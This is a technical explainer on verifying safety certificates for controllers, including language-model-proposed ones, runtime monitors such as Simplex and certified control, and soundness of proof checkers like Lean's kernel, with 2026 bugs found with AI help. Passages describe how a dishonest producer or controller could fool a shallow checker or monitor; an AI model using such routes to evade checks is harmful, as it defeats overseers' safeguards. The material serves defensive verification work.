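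The solvers nevertheless settled 253 of the 296 obligations behind the 81 certificates, and Lean proofs covered the other 43. For most obligations, the trusted base therefore includes an SMT solver, which is a much larger program than a proof kernel.

LLM2Cert also did better than five earlier methods. On the 51 problems that at least one of them could handle, LLM2Cert verified 40, while the earlier methods together verified 19 by their own standards. Eleven of those 19 results held up when Cao and colleagues applied the exact conditions. LLM2Cert missed two of the 19.

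The difference between 19 and 11 comes from a slightly looser standard of proof in the earlier methods. Near the target, a Lyapunov function and its rate of decrease both approach zero, so a solver that works with a tolerance can't determine their signs. Several published methods therefore leave out a small disc around the target. Their results show that the machine comes close to the target, but not that it settles exactly there. The solver dReal can also report that a slightly weakened version of the question has a solution, which neither proves nor refutes the original condition.

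Few of the 24 failures are evidence that the machine itself is unsafe. In most, LLM2Cert ran out of time or produced nothing usable. In ten, a request for a Lean proof timed out or the 40 minutes ended. In six, the language model never produced a candidate that the program could read, and another run stopped when it hit the provider's request limit. Three of the 24 runs also found a confirmed violation of some condition.

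Before attempting a proof, LLM2Cert tests each candidate at up to 5,000 sampled states and discards it if it violates a condition at any of them. Passing this test does not count towards the verdict.

The experiment covers a modest range of controllers. Many of the problems have no inputs to choose and require only a certificate, and just nine of the 296 obligations concern limits on a controller's inputs. The controllers that LLM2Cert does propose are formulas, which are easier to analyse than large networks.

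### Controllers that are neural networks

If the controller is a neural network, the checker needs a limit on the network's output over a range of states. A simple method is to calculate the highest and lowest values that each part of the network can produce over a box of states.

For the tank, the box is the range from 0 to 4 metres, and the proof must show that the next level, 0.9h + π(h), is at most 4. In this box, 0.9h is at most 3.6 and the inlet setting π(h) is at most 0.8, so the next level is at most 4.4. The proof fails because the calculation combines the outflow from a full tank with the inlet setting for an empty one.

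Splitting the box in two fixes this. From 0 to 2 metres, the next level is at most 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. From 2 to 4 metres, the inlet setting is at most 0.4, so the next level is at most 3.6 + 0.4 = 4, which is just low enough. This kind of certificate lists the boxes and a limit for each. The checker confirms that the boxes cover the whole range and that every limit is correct and low enough.

*Linear bound propagation* reduces the need for splitting by using sloping lines instead of fixed numbers as limits. From 0 to 4 metres, the tank's network follows the line 0.8 − 0.2h. Keeping this formula gives a next level of 0.7h + 0.8, which is at most 3.6, so one box is enough. A neuron that switches between on and off inside the box does not follow a single line, but two lines can enclose its output. For example, if its input z lies between −1 and 1, then max(0, z) is never above (z + 1)/2.

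Marabou, a program for verifying networks, instead treats each neuron exactly. A neuron that computes max(0, z) is either on, with output z, or off, with output 0, and it is linear in both cases. Marabou first looks for a solution using only the linear equations and the limits on each quantity. If the solution breaks the rule for some neuron, Marabou splits the problem into a case where a neuron is on and a case where it is off, and continues with each. The cases form a tree, and the claim is proved when no branch has a solution.

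The toy network of Desmartin and colleagues, with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, shows how this works. The neurons' outputs a and b and the final output y follow

a = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂), b = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = 2b − a.

The limits on a and b were enough to show that y cannot lie between 4 and 5. Suppose the question is instead whether y can lie between 1.5 and 2. Those limits no longer settle it, so Marabou would have to split. Neuron a is always on, because its input is never negative, which leaves two cases for b:

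- If b is off, then y = −a, which is at most 0.
- If b is on, then y = 2(x₂ − x₁) − (2x₁ + x₂) = x₂ − 4x₁, which is at most 1.

Neither case reaches 1.5, so the answer is no. The certificate is a tree with two leaves, each holding a list of Farkas multipliers that combine the equations into a contradiction. When b is on, the equations are 2x₁ + x₂ − a = 0, x₂ − x₁ − b = 0 and 2b − a − y = 0. The multipliers −1, 2 and 1 turn them into x₂ − 4x₁ − y = 0, which is impossible because the left side is at most 1 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. The checker does this arithmetic at each leaf and confirms that every split covers both cases. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou selected the neurons to split.

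Omri Isac and colleagues added this kind of certificate to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). As *Marabou 2.0* (2024) explains, the program builds the tree while it searches and starts the checker once it has concluded that no solution exists. The tree can also record limits Marabou finds during the search. In an example from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), multipliers show that a neuron's input is at most 0, and it follows by a further rule that its output must be 0. Later steps can use the new limit without another split.

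In the tests by Isac and colleagues, the checker failed to derive a contradiction at 77 leaves, probably because of rounding in Marabou's calculations. These were a small share of the total, but they show why a separate check is useful. Marabou had reported that those cases had no solution, but the evidence it supplied did not prove it.

The certificates also cover only a simplified version of each question, because Marabou simplifies the question before it starts to record the proof. If the simplification contained an error, the checker could accept a correct proof of the wrong claim. *Marabou 2.0* adds that certificates are available for only some of the program's features.

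Proof size is another limit. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the number of splits and the size of the proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Twenty neurons that all need splitting could produce about a million leaves. Each leaf still takes little computation to check, and its certificate can be short. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that if linear conditions on d unknowns have no solution, at most d + 1 multipliers need to be nonzero. It also writes the multipliers as exact fractions, so rounding in the solver cannot affect the check.

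These methods check a network alone, but a safety claim is about the closed loop of network and machine. The tank is a simple case because the equation for its next level is linear. An engineer can add that equation to the network's equations and check whether a level between 0 and 4 can lead to one above 4. If the machine's equations contain cosines or products of variables, the checker also needs reliable bounds on those terms.

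### Three levels of checking

A file of boxes and bounds can look like a proof without being one. *Verification Certificates*, part of the documentation for TorchLean, a project that brings neural networks into Lean, makes this clear. It describes a file format for results from α,β-CROWN, a verifier that splits a box of inputs into smaller ones and uses bound propagation on each. For each small box, or leaf, the file lists the box's edges, the lower bounds that α,β-CROWN calculated and the thresholds they must exceed.

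TorchLean distinguishes three levels of checking. The tank's certificate, with limits of 2.6 and 4 metres for its two boxes, shows the difference:

1. *The file is consistent.* The checker confirms that each box lies within the range from 0 to 4 and that the limits in the file are no higher than 4.
2. *The limits are right.* The checker repeats the calculation from the network's two numbers and the tank's equation, and obtains 2.6 and 4 itself.
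3. *The method is right.* Somebody has also proved that this calculation always gives a valid limit. For the tank, the proof is that the sum of two quantities can never exceed the sum of their highest values.

A dishonest producer can easily deceive a checker that stops at the first level. For an unsafe controller, it could submit a file that gives every box a limit of 3 metres. The file would pass because it is consistent and the check doesn't use the controller's weights. Premise 1 would then be false, because a file can satisfy the checker's conditions while the claim is untrue.

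At the second level, the producer can no longer invent numbers, but a mistake in the method would also affect the checker. Only the third level proves the claim.

The undated documentation for version 0.1 of the format puts it at the first level. Lean confirms that the leaves lie inside the outer box, that each leaf marked as verified has a limit above its threshold, and that the parts of the file are consistent with each other. It takes the limits from α,β-CROWN. TorchLean mentions recalculating them as a possible later step.

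The listed checks also do not test whether the leaves fill the outer box. A file for the tank could contain boxes from 0 to 1 metres and from 3 to 4 metres but none in between. To support a claim about every state, the checker must rule out such gaps too.

### How large a system can be

For complicated machines, researchers often use a neural network as the certificate, because a network can approximate almost any shape of boundary. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A training program adjusts the network until it satisfies the barrier conditions at sampled states, and a verifier then has to prove that it satisfies them at every state. Some researchers make the proof easier by first training a smaller network to imitate the original.

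The proof is the computationally demanding part. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen et al., 2025) attributes this to the size of the network and the number of state variables. SMT solvers scale poorly with both because they reason about the exact nonlinear formulas.

Vertovec and colleagues replace these formulas with linear limits. They divide the states into small regions (triangles, if there are two variables) and calculate limits on W and its slopes in each. The rate dW/dt contains products of slopes and speeds, which are not linear, so they use McCormick relaxation to put linear limits on the products. For example, if a slope a is at least 1 and a speed b is at least 3, then (a − 1)(b − 3) is at least 0, so ab is at least 3a + b − 3, which is linear. If the limits are too loose to settle a region, the program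 divides it further. A graphics processor can check many regions in parallel.

This let them verify larger networks than methods based on SMT solvers could. When Cao and colleagues ran the method on eight of their problems, it verified four, and all four results remained valid under the exact conditions. LLM2Cert verified seven of the eight, but its certificates were formulas.

Vertovec and colleagues' method shows only that a safe input exists at every state within the boundary, not that a particular controller applies one.

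When a checker fails to find a proof, the certificate may be wrong or the limits may have been too loose. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that settles which is true for networks built from neurons like the tank's. Such a network is made of flat pieces that meet at creases. A network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ pieces, but only those that the boundary W = 0 passes through matter. The boundary holds exactly when the machine's motion does not decrease W at any point on these pieces where W = 0. The counterexample W = −x³ cannot arise here, because a flat piece that crosses zero does not level off there.

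The two-variable example shows how a certificate can fail this test. Suppose somebody submits W = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which four such neurons can calculate. Its boundary is a diamond with corners 1 unit from the origin, so only four flat pieces matter. At the top corner, (0, 1), the controller of Cao and colleagues gives ẋ₁ = 1 and ẋ₂ = −0.9. The state moves right faster than it moves down, so it leaves the diamond. The new certificate is therefore wrong, although the circle proves that the machine is still safe. Ren and colleagues report that no earlier method could show that a certificate of this kind was wrong.

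In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certify by far the largest systems, a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a network of oscillators with 13,659. The problems of Cao and colleagues have at most ten state variables.

This is possible because the method assumes the machine is *monotone*, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. The tank without its controller is monotone, because more liquid now, or more inflow, means more liquid a minute later. Traffic can behave similarly, with more cars on one road leading to more cars on the next. The method also assumes that any state above an unsafe one is unsafe too, as is the case when the danger is overflow.

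Under these assumptions, one test can check a whole box. No point in the box leads to a higher next state than the highest corner does, so if the next state from that corner is low enough, the rest are too. For the tank with its controller, the corner is 4 metres and the next level is 3.6 metres, so the next level from any lower starting level is at most 3.6 metres. A box with 1,000 variables still has only one highest corner to test, while a grid with 100 values of each variable would need 100¹⁰⁰⁰ tests.

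Alavi and colleagues prove that a monotone system with such an unsafe set is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate, so limiting the search to monotone certificates doesn't exclude any safe system of this kind. The method works without the system's equations, as long as a simulator can calculate the next step from any chosen state. The number of simulator runs grows in proportion to the number of variables, under mild conditions on how the method divides the states.

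The number of variables is therefore a poor measure of difficulty by itself. Ten separate tanks have ten variables, but proving them safe only requires doing the same short calculation ten times. Cao and colleagues collected published problems, found 29 with five or more variables, and kept only seven of those. They removed many of the rest because the extra variables had no real influence on the others, or because the controller cancelled out everything difficult.

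The assumption of monotonicity rests on what engineers know about the machine, so it belongs to the trusted base. A controller can make it false. Suppose the controller opens the tank's inlet fully below 3.9 metres and shuts it above that. From 4 metres, the next level is 3.6, so a test at the highest corner passes. But from 3.8 metres, the next level is 4.42, which is above the line.

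## Checking a certificate for each action while the controller runs

A certificate for a whole controller has to cover every state the machine might reach. With run-time checking, the controller becomes the producer, and for each action it proposes, it only has to supply evidence that the action is safe at that moment. The checker is a *monitor* that blocks any action without sufficient evidence.

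The tank's monitor allows an action only if the level will be at most 4 metres a minute later. Each approval covers only that minute, but the tank stays safe indefinitely because the monitor can always shut the inlet instead. If the level starts at or below 4 metres, shutting the inlet brings it to 3.6 metres or less. Either way, the level is at most 4 metres a minute later, so the same reasoning applies to the next proposal. This argument doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it still holds if somebody retrains or replaces the controller. It does require a *fallback*, a safe action the monitor can take when it refuses a proposal.

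### A backup controller that takes over

Engineers already add a second controller to protect machines from controllers they cannot verify. In the *Simplex architecture*, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, two controllers run side by side. The one that normally operates the machine may be complicated, even a neural network. The backup is simple and designed with well-understood methods. Its designers work out the *recovery region*, the set of states from which the backup can always keep the machine safe. The backup takes over when the machine reaches the edge of this region.

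The recovery region can be smaller than the set of states that are still safe. Suppose the tank's valve can close by only a quarter of its range each minute. If the level is 4.8 metres and the inlet is fully open, the tank has not overflowed, but it is too late to prevent an overflow. Even if the valve starts to close at once, the level a minute later is 0.9 × 4.8 + 0.75 = 5.07 metres. From 4.7 metres, the level peaks at about 4.98 metres and then falls. With the inlet fully open, the backup has to take over before the level passes about 4.72 metres.

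The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. A complex controller flies the aircraft, and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the limits of the earlier design.

Simplex requires no evidence from the main controller, but it does need the machine's state. The tank's gauge supplies this directly. A car's state includes the position of everything around it, which the car must compute from camera images and other sensor readings, often with large neural networks. This step, called *perception*, remains in the trusted base of a Simplex design.

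Jackson and colleagues consider a self-driving car's perception more complicated and error-prone than its control. It is also hard to say what a proof about perception should establish. Engineers use machine learning for perception because they cannot write down exactly which images contain a pedestrian.

### Three demands on a monitor

One might give the monitor a simpler perception system of its own. Jackson and colleagues considered this and concluded that it would not work for cars, because a monitor should meet three demands:

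- It should be *verifiable*, meaning small and simple enough to prove correct.
- It should be *tolerant*, meaning that it intervenes only when the proposed action is dangerous.
- It should be *sensitive*, meaning that it prevents accidents in a wide range of ordinary conditions and does not merely make them less severe.

A monitor that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive but not tolerant. Automatic emergency braking uses radar to detect a car close ahead, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision, so it is not sensitive enough. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe driving, can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it relies on the car's full perception system and is probably too complex to verify.

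Snow shows why the demands conflict. Many self-driving cars measure distances with LiDAR, a laser sensor, and in snowfall some of its readings come from the flakes. A monitor that brakes only when at least a tenth of the readings ahead are close would miss a motorcycle that blocks less than a tenth of the view. A lower threshold would catch the motorcycle, but then snow could stop the car on an empty road. A program that distinguishes flakes from obstacles would avoid both errors but make the monitor much harder to verify.

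The team's solution, *certified control*, leaves the filtering to the main controller. The monitor checks only the evidence that the controller selects.

### How laser readings can rule out an obstacle

The team's main example is a certificate for continuing straight ahead. The controller labels a LiDAR point as snow if it has few neighbours compared with the average point. It leaves those points out, arranges the rest in horizontal rows and sends them to the monitor.

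The controller can safely make this selection because each reading is physical evidence that nothing blocked the straight line from the LiDAR unit to the point that reflected the light. A controller that leaves out the readings from a real obstacle creates a hole in the evidence. The monitor looks for such holes in an upright rectangle across the lane, at the distance the car needs to stop. It makes three checks:

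- *Distance:* No point is closer than the stopping distance.
- *Spread:* The points extend across the full width and height of the rectangle.
- *Density:* Neighbouring points in a row are no further apart than a set limit, and neither are neighbouring rows. Each point also lies close to the stated height of its row.

Suppose the points in a row are at most 10 centimetres apart. An object 15 centimetres wide in the lane at that height must then block the line to at least one of them. If the object were within the stopping distance, the laser would hit it and that reading would fail the distance check, so if every reading passed, no such object is there. An object nearer to the car is no harder to detect, because it hides a wider part of the rectangle.

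The same reasoning works for height, with an allowance for points that stray from their row. Together, the checks rule out any obstacle that exceeds both a minimum width and a minimum height. The designers must set these limits, because a controller that could choose its own spacing could get any hole accepted.

### Trials and proofs

The team tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. They dropped confetti-like paper in front of it to imitate snow. The controller filtered out the paper, and the monitor accepted the certificate when there was enough room ahead. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables used to represent fallen branches. The missing points left gaps, so the density check failed and the monitor prevented the car from driving on.

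Jackson and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran, so the results show that the method can work but not how reliably. The readings in the trials were also unsigned, so a dishonest controller could have invented points, although the altered controller they tested was only faulty.

Signing looks fast enough to add. In separate timing tests, signing and checking 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds when the sensor and the monitor shared a secret key. It took about half a second with RSA, a common method that needs no shared secret. The signed data should also include the time, or the controller could resubmit old readings from an empty road.

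The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the controller functions that build the certificate have 2,162. Two general-purpose libraries account for 2,064 of those 2,162 lines, so the team's own certificate code is only about three times as long as the monitor. But a proof about the controller would also have to cover the libraries. This controller used no machine learning, and the difference in size would be much larger for a full perception system.

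The checker's size matters because proving software correct takes a lot of work. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof is about 200,000 lines long and took 25 to 30 person-years.

The form of the certificate also affects the size of the monitor. The monitor that ran on the car sorted the points itself. The team later required the controller to supply them in order, along with the height of each row. This removed Python's sorting function from the trusted base and made the monitor easier to verify.

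The team proved by hand that this later version's code tests exactly the conditions in its specification. A separate argument has to show that these conditions rule out obstacles. Its central step is that, within a single row, any stretch longer than the largest gap contains a point. The team proved this step by hand and also checked it with the SMT solver Z3 for up to 100 points (the published code stops at 99).

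The extension to two dimensions contains a small error. Jackson and colleagues give the minimum height as the largest row spacing plus the largest distance by which a point may stray from its row. That distance should be added twice. If rows are 10 centimetres apart and points may stray by 2, their formula gives 12 centimetres. But if the points in the lower row were all 2 centimetres too low and those in the upper row 2 centimetres too high, the gap would be 14 centimetres, and an obstacle 13 centimetres tall could fit into it.

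The error is easy to correct, but it makes premise 1 false for the claim as stated. Z3 could not have found the error, because the team queried it only about points on a line.

### What the evidence leaves out

The checks can miss a tall, very thin pole or a slanted bar. Thin horizontal obstacles are harder for this sensor to detect, because it scans at fixed heights and the designers cannot reduce the spacing between rows. The monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so it blocks driving towards either.

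A certificate describes the road at one moment, and another car may enter the lane a second later. Jackson and colleagues suggest that future certificates could include rules about crossing traffic. They also designed certificates for lane markings in camera images but have not verified the monitors for those certificates.

The trusted base still includes the sensors, the actuators, and the low-level controller that operates the brakes and steering. If a LiDAR unit reports that a wall is further away than it is, a certificate based on its signed readings can pass the check even though the action would drive the vehicle into the wall.

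The method also assumes that the controller bases its actions on findings it can submit as evidence. Some self-driving systems use *end-to-end learning*, in which a single network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network never produces a separate finding that the lane is clear. An engineer could add a program that collects LiDAR points as evidence, but the network's decisions would not depend on them, so the monitor might often reject those decisions.

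### When a refusal is dangerous

A monitor that requires evidence may block a safe action because a bug prevented the controller from building a good certificate. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they admit that this is more problematic when the intervention is itself risky, and they call emergency braking on a highway with no obstacle clearly unacceptable. Stopping can lead to a crash, as it did behind the Waymo that stopped on a freeway. Handing control to a human driver is not a reliable alternative, because people become less alert when they have little to do.

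Even the tank needs a better fallback than shutting the inlet if its specification includes a second danger. Suppose the tank feeds a pump that breaks when the level falls below 1 metre. With the inlet kept shut, a level that starts at 4 metres falls below 1 metre in the 14th minute. A fallback that sets the inlet to 0.3 avoids this. It takes any level between 1 and 4 metres to one between 1.2 and 3.9 metres a minute later, so the tank can stay on this setting indefinitely. The monitor can allow any proposal that keeps the level between 1 and 4 metres and use the fallback otherwise.

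This fallback is also a controller with its own safety claim, and engineers have to prove that claim before they rely on the fallback. Here the proof takes two calculations, and the setting does not depend on the gauge.

Cars have no setting that is safe indefinitely in all traffic. The LiDAR certificate ensures that the car has room to brake for an obstacle of the covered size, provided the stopping distance includes the distance the car travels before the next check. It does not cover traffic behind the car. Pulling over would often be safer than stopping in the lane, but the car would need evidence that the shoulder is clear. If the monitor rejected an action because perception had failed, the car may be unable to provide that evidence.

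Designers can reduce the problem by requiring each certificate to show that a fallback will still be available after the proposed action. The fallback must avoid all the dangers in the specification, including those the monitor's usual check does not cover.

### Checking a neural certificate only where the machine may go

A fallback is more likely to work if the warning comes early. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, obtain early warnings from barrier certificates that are neural networks. Verifying such a certificate for every state may take too long, but a machine visits only a small part of its state space. Their monitor checks the certificate around the states that the machine could soon reach:

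1. It observes the current state and uses the known limits on the controller's inputs to calculate a region containing every state the machine could reach within a chosen time.
2. If this region contains no unsafe state, the machine carries on.
3. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for the certificate's boundary, where W = 0. It checks the barrier conditions on the flat piece of the network that it finds there.
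4. It continues with neighbouring pieces in the region, each of which differs by one neuron being on or off. If any piece violates the conditions, it triggers the fallback.

Each check takes time, so the monitor has to look further ahead than the warning time it must provide. If it observes the machine every 0.1 seconds and finishes each check within that time, it has to look an extra 0.2 seconds ahead, because one interval passes during the calculation and another before the next verdict. Henzinger and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an approval guarantees that the certificate is valid along the machine's path for the whole warning time.

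The monitor was tested in simulations of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new control input every 0.1 seconds. It took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average to look as far as 20 seconds ahead. In 323 runs, it raised no warning about two small certificates that a conventional verifier had already proved valid in 50 and 253 seconds.

For a larger certificate, with eight layers of 16 neurons, the conventional verifier returned no result within two hours. The monitor found violations in 5 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 runs when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A violation means that the certificate was wrong somewhere in the region the monitor examined. The certificate may still be valid along the path the satellite takes, so these results do not mean that the satellite was about to become unsafe in 164 runs.

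The guarantee depends on the satellite's equations. The monitor has only the range of the controller's inputs, so its verdict covers the actual controller only if the conditions hold for every input in that range. The theorem also requires every check to finish on time, but 16 milliseconds is an average, and checks may take longer near the boundary, where the monitor has more pieces to examine. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the fallback may act too late if the machine is already close to leaving the certified region.

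### Repairing a certificate after the surroundings change

A correct certificate can stop being enough after deployment. If somebody leaves a crate in a robot's path, the specification has a new unsafe region that neither the controller nor the certificate accounts for. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, keep the original certificate for most of the state space and repair it only near the new obstacle.

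Their program draws a box around the obstacle, which by default extends beyond it on each side by twice its size. Outside the box, the old controller and certificate stay in use. Inside, the program tries up to three repairs:

1. It keeps the controller and recalculates only the last layer of the certificate network. This is quick because the conditions are linear in that layer's weights.
2. If that fails, it adjusts the controller as well.
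3. If that also fails, it retrains both the controller and the certificate inside the box.

The program checks the conditions at grid points and allows for changes between those points, as in the proof from five tests of the tank. It then checks that a machine entering or leaving the box stays on the safe side of the certificate that applies next. If every check passes, the combined certificate proves that the machine never enters the old or new unsafe regions.

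Lv and colleagues tested this on four small control problems, each with five added obstacles. The method succeeded every time. The table compares the time it took with the time needed to retrain the controller and certificate for the whole state space.

| Control problem | Repair for first obstacle (seconds) | Full retraining for first obstacle (seconds) | Repair for third obstacle (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
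| B1 | 68 | 1,516 | 14 |
| B2 | 50 | 1,310 | 11 |
| Mountain car | 322 | 1,114 | 29 |
| Pendulum | 932 | No result in two hours | 86 |

Later repairs were faster because they could start from an earlier one. Lv and colleagues report an average speed-up of 17.3 times over full retraining, but the average covers only the three cases in which retraining succeeded, and the individual speed-ups range from about 3 to 26 times. After five obstacles, the repaired controllers' average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controllers'.

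They also compared repair with *shielding*, in which a monitor overrides unsafe actions without changing the controller. On problem B1 with three obstacles, the shield intervened 1,354 times in 200 runs and used 573 seconds of computing time, while repair took 96 seconds in total. Shielding makes more sense for an obstacle that soon disappears, because a repair would be of little use once the obstacle is gone.

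The full guarantee returns only after the repair and its checks succeed. For the pendulum's first obstacle, this took more than 15 minutes, during which a real machine would have needed a fallback. The method also assumes that the equations are exact and that perception has located the obstacle correctly. This puts perception back in the trusted base, although certified control was designed to take it out.

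### When nobody has the equations

*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) uses certificates to find mistakes when engineers can run a machine or simulator but have no equations for it. The monitor observes the state every 0.1 seconds and uses the difference between two successive values of the certificate W to estimate how fast W is changing. It warns if the machine enters an unsafe state or if W violates one of the barrier conditions. A second version estimates the time until a violation and can warn in advance. The states that trigger warnings become new training data for the controller, the certificate or both.

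Yu and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 others. The original controller kept clear of them 93.99% of the time. Retraining it on the warnings from 1,000 runs raised this to 99.13%. Retraining it only on states in which the drone was already unsafe raised this to 96.61%, so the certificate's warnings improved the controller more than the failures found by ordinary testing did.

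In a second experiment, a ship had to avoid 32 others. Its controller was already safe nearly all the time, so retraining changed only the certificate, which then violated its conditions much less often.

Neither result is a proof. In the drone experiment, W met the condition on its rate of change 91% of the time, up from 45%, but a barrier certificate has to meet its conditions at every state they cover. Yu and colleagues state that their method gives no guarantee and that retraining could make a controller worse, although this did not happen in their experiments. The retrained controller has a better test record, and any claim that it is safe still has to be judged on that record.

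## Whether the checker itself can be trusted

The argument for certificates has so far assumed premise 2, which says that the checker accepts an answer only if the condition W holds. But a checker is a program and can have bugs. If a second program checks the first, somebody has to check the second. The chain can go on forever, loop back on itself or stop at a program that nobody has checked. A critic can therefore object that people who use certificates still have to trust software, and might as well have trusted the controller.

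The critic is right that the chain of checks has to end somewhere, but a small checker is a much better place to end it than a trained network. Each training run produces a new network, while the same checker can be used for thousands of controllers, so many people have years to examine, attack and repair it. In the tank example, the chain ends with three inequalities that anyone can work out by hand.

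Most certificates are too long to check by hand. To make the checker more trustworthy, engineers can keep it small enough to read, prove it correct, or run several checkers written by different programmers. In 2026, people began to use language models to search for flaws in checkers, which tested all three approaches.

### Keeping the checker small

Some checkers are only a few dozen lines long, such as the 32-line monitor on the remote-controlled car. A proof assistant's kernel is longer because it has to handle almost any mathematical argument. The kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a very simple logic, has roughly 400 lines. Lean's official kernel has several thousand lines of C++, and the kernel of Rocq (formerly Coq) has tens of thousands of lines of OCaml.

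Part of the difference comes from *inductive types*, which are kinds of data that a user defines by listing the ways to build them. A whole number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another whole number. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel takes such a definition and derives the rules for computing with the new type and for proving things about it by induction. If the kernel accepts an invalid definition, those rules may contradict each other.

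A contradiction anywhere in the system makes the whole system useless, because every statement follows from it. People who attack a kernel therefore try to make it accept a *proof of falsehood*, which is a proof of a statement that is false by definition. Anyone who has one can prove both that the tank never overflows and that it always does.

According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2025), nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. The Lean 4 kernel gained new features, partly to make it faster, including arithmetic with very large numbers and *nested* inductive types, in which the type being defined appears inside another type (a tree, for example, may hold a list of smaller trees). The new features introduced some soundness bugs.

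A kernel's line count also excludes everything the kernel runs on, so reading every line of the kernel would not reveal faults there. In August 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug in the runtime, the code that manages memory for every Lean program. A counter could overflow and corrupt memory. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), an attacker with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could use this bug to prove a false statement. The same release requires a newer version of GMP, a widely used library for large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases.

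### Proving the checker correct

A programmer can also prove that the checker is sound. The more of the running system the proof covers, the less the user has to take on trust.

Desmartin and colleagues wrote a verified checker for the certificates that Marabou produces for neural networks. An earlier checker, written in C++, used rounded arithmetic, and nobody had proved its code correct. The new one uses exact arithmetic and is written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. They proved that if the checker accepts a tree of cases with its Farkas multipliers, the network's equations have no solution within the stated bounds. Trusting the verdict still depends on trusting Imandra itself, the compiler that turns the checker into a running program, and the step in which Marabou simplifies the question before it starts to record a proof.

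In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof that every theorem it accepts is true in the standard interpretation of its logic. The proof extends down to the machine code that the processor runs, so a dishonest compiler like Thompson's can't introduce a flaw unnoticed. Users still have to trust the processor, the formal description of its instructions, and HOL4, the proof assistant that checked the proof. The proof also assumes that a certain amount of set theory is free of contradictions.

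Every such proof needs an assumption of this kind. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of logic that can handle arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Carneiro points out that this rules out a proof inside Lean that Lean is unconditionally sound. Whoever proves a checker sound must assume something stronger than the checker's own logic.

Carneiro's lean4lean is a second checker for Lean, written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro is also trying to prove lean4lean correct, and this work has exposed one soundness bug in the official kernel.

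The proof is far from finished. It depends on conjectures about Lean's logic, including one that all the types an expression can have are equivalent. Carneiro published a proof of that conjecture in earlier work, but it contained an error. He still expects the conjecture to be true, and he has another argument for the logic's soundness that doesn't depend on this conjecture. The largest gap concerns inductive types. Lean4lean checks them in practice, but Carneiro has not yet worked out exactly which conditions a valid definition must meet.

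Lean4lean closely follows the structure of the official kernel. A proof about one is therefore good evidence about the other, but the two are also likely to contain the same mistakes.

### What searches turned up in 2026

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel flaw. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, the language model that also proposed the controller in Cao and colleagues' main example. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the flaw to get any theorem accepted. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the flaw gave an attacker little that was new.

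The next one was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar, one of the creators of Candle, published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians have been unable to settle the question for almost a century. Kumar made his proof with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust.

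The proof was invalid. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post that quotes the Lean developers' account at length, describes two unrelated mistakes. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a nested inductive definition. Nanoda checked that part but lacked a different check, which let an expression in the proof get through. Lean4lean had the same flaw as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. Inductive types are also where Carneiro's proof has its largest gap.

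Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of falsehood and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a repair within an hour, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced it the same day. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the flaw in nanoda, which was repaired about a week before the report on Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the language model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's repair, suggested that both flaws surfaced at about the same time because language models had become strong enough to find them.

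The developers then searched the kernel for similar problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists a dozen kernel repairs and precautions, including the two from July. On 21 August, the developers closed three more routes to a false proof. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). One was the overflowing counter. Another came from a shortcut that let the kernel reuse earlier comparisons, which made some results depend on the order of the comparisons. In the third, the kernel failed to reject certain badly formed expressions and then skipped a safeguard.

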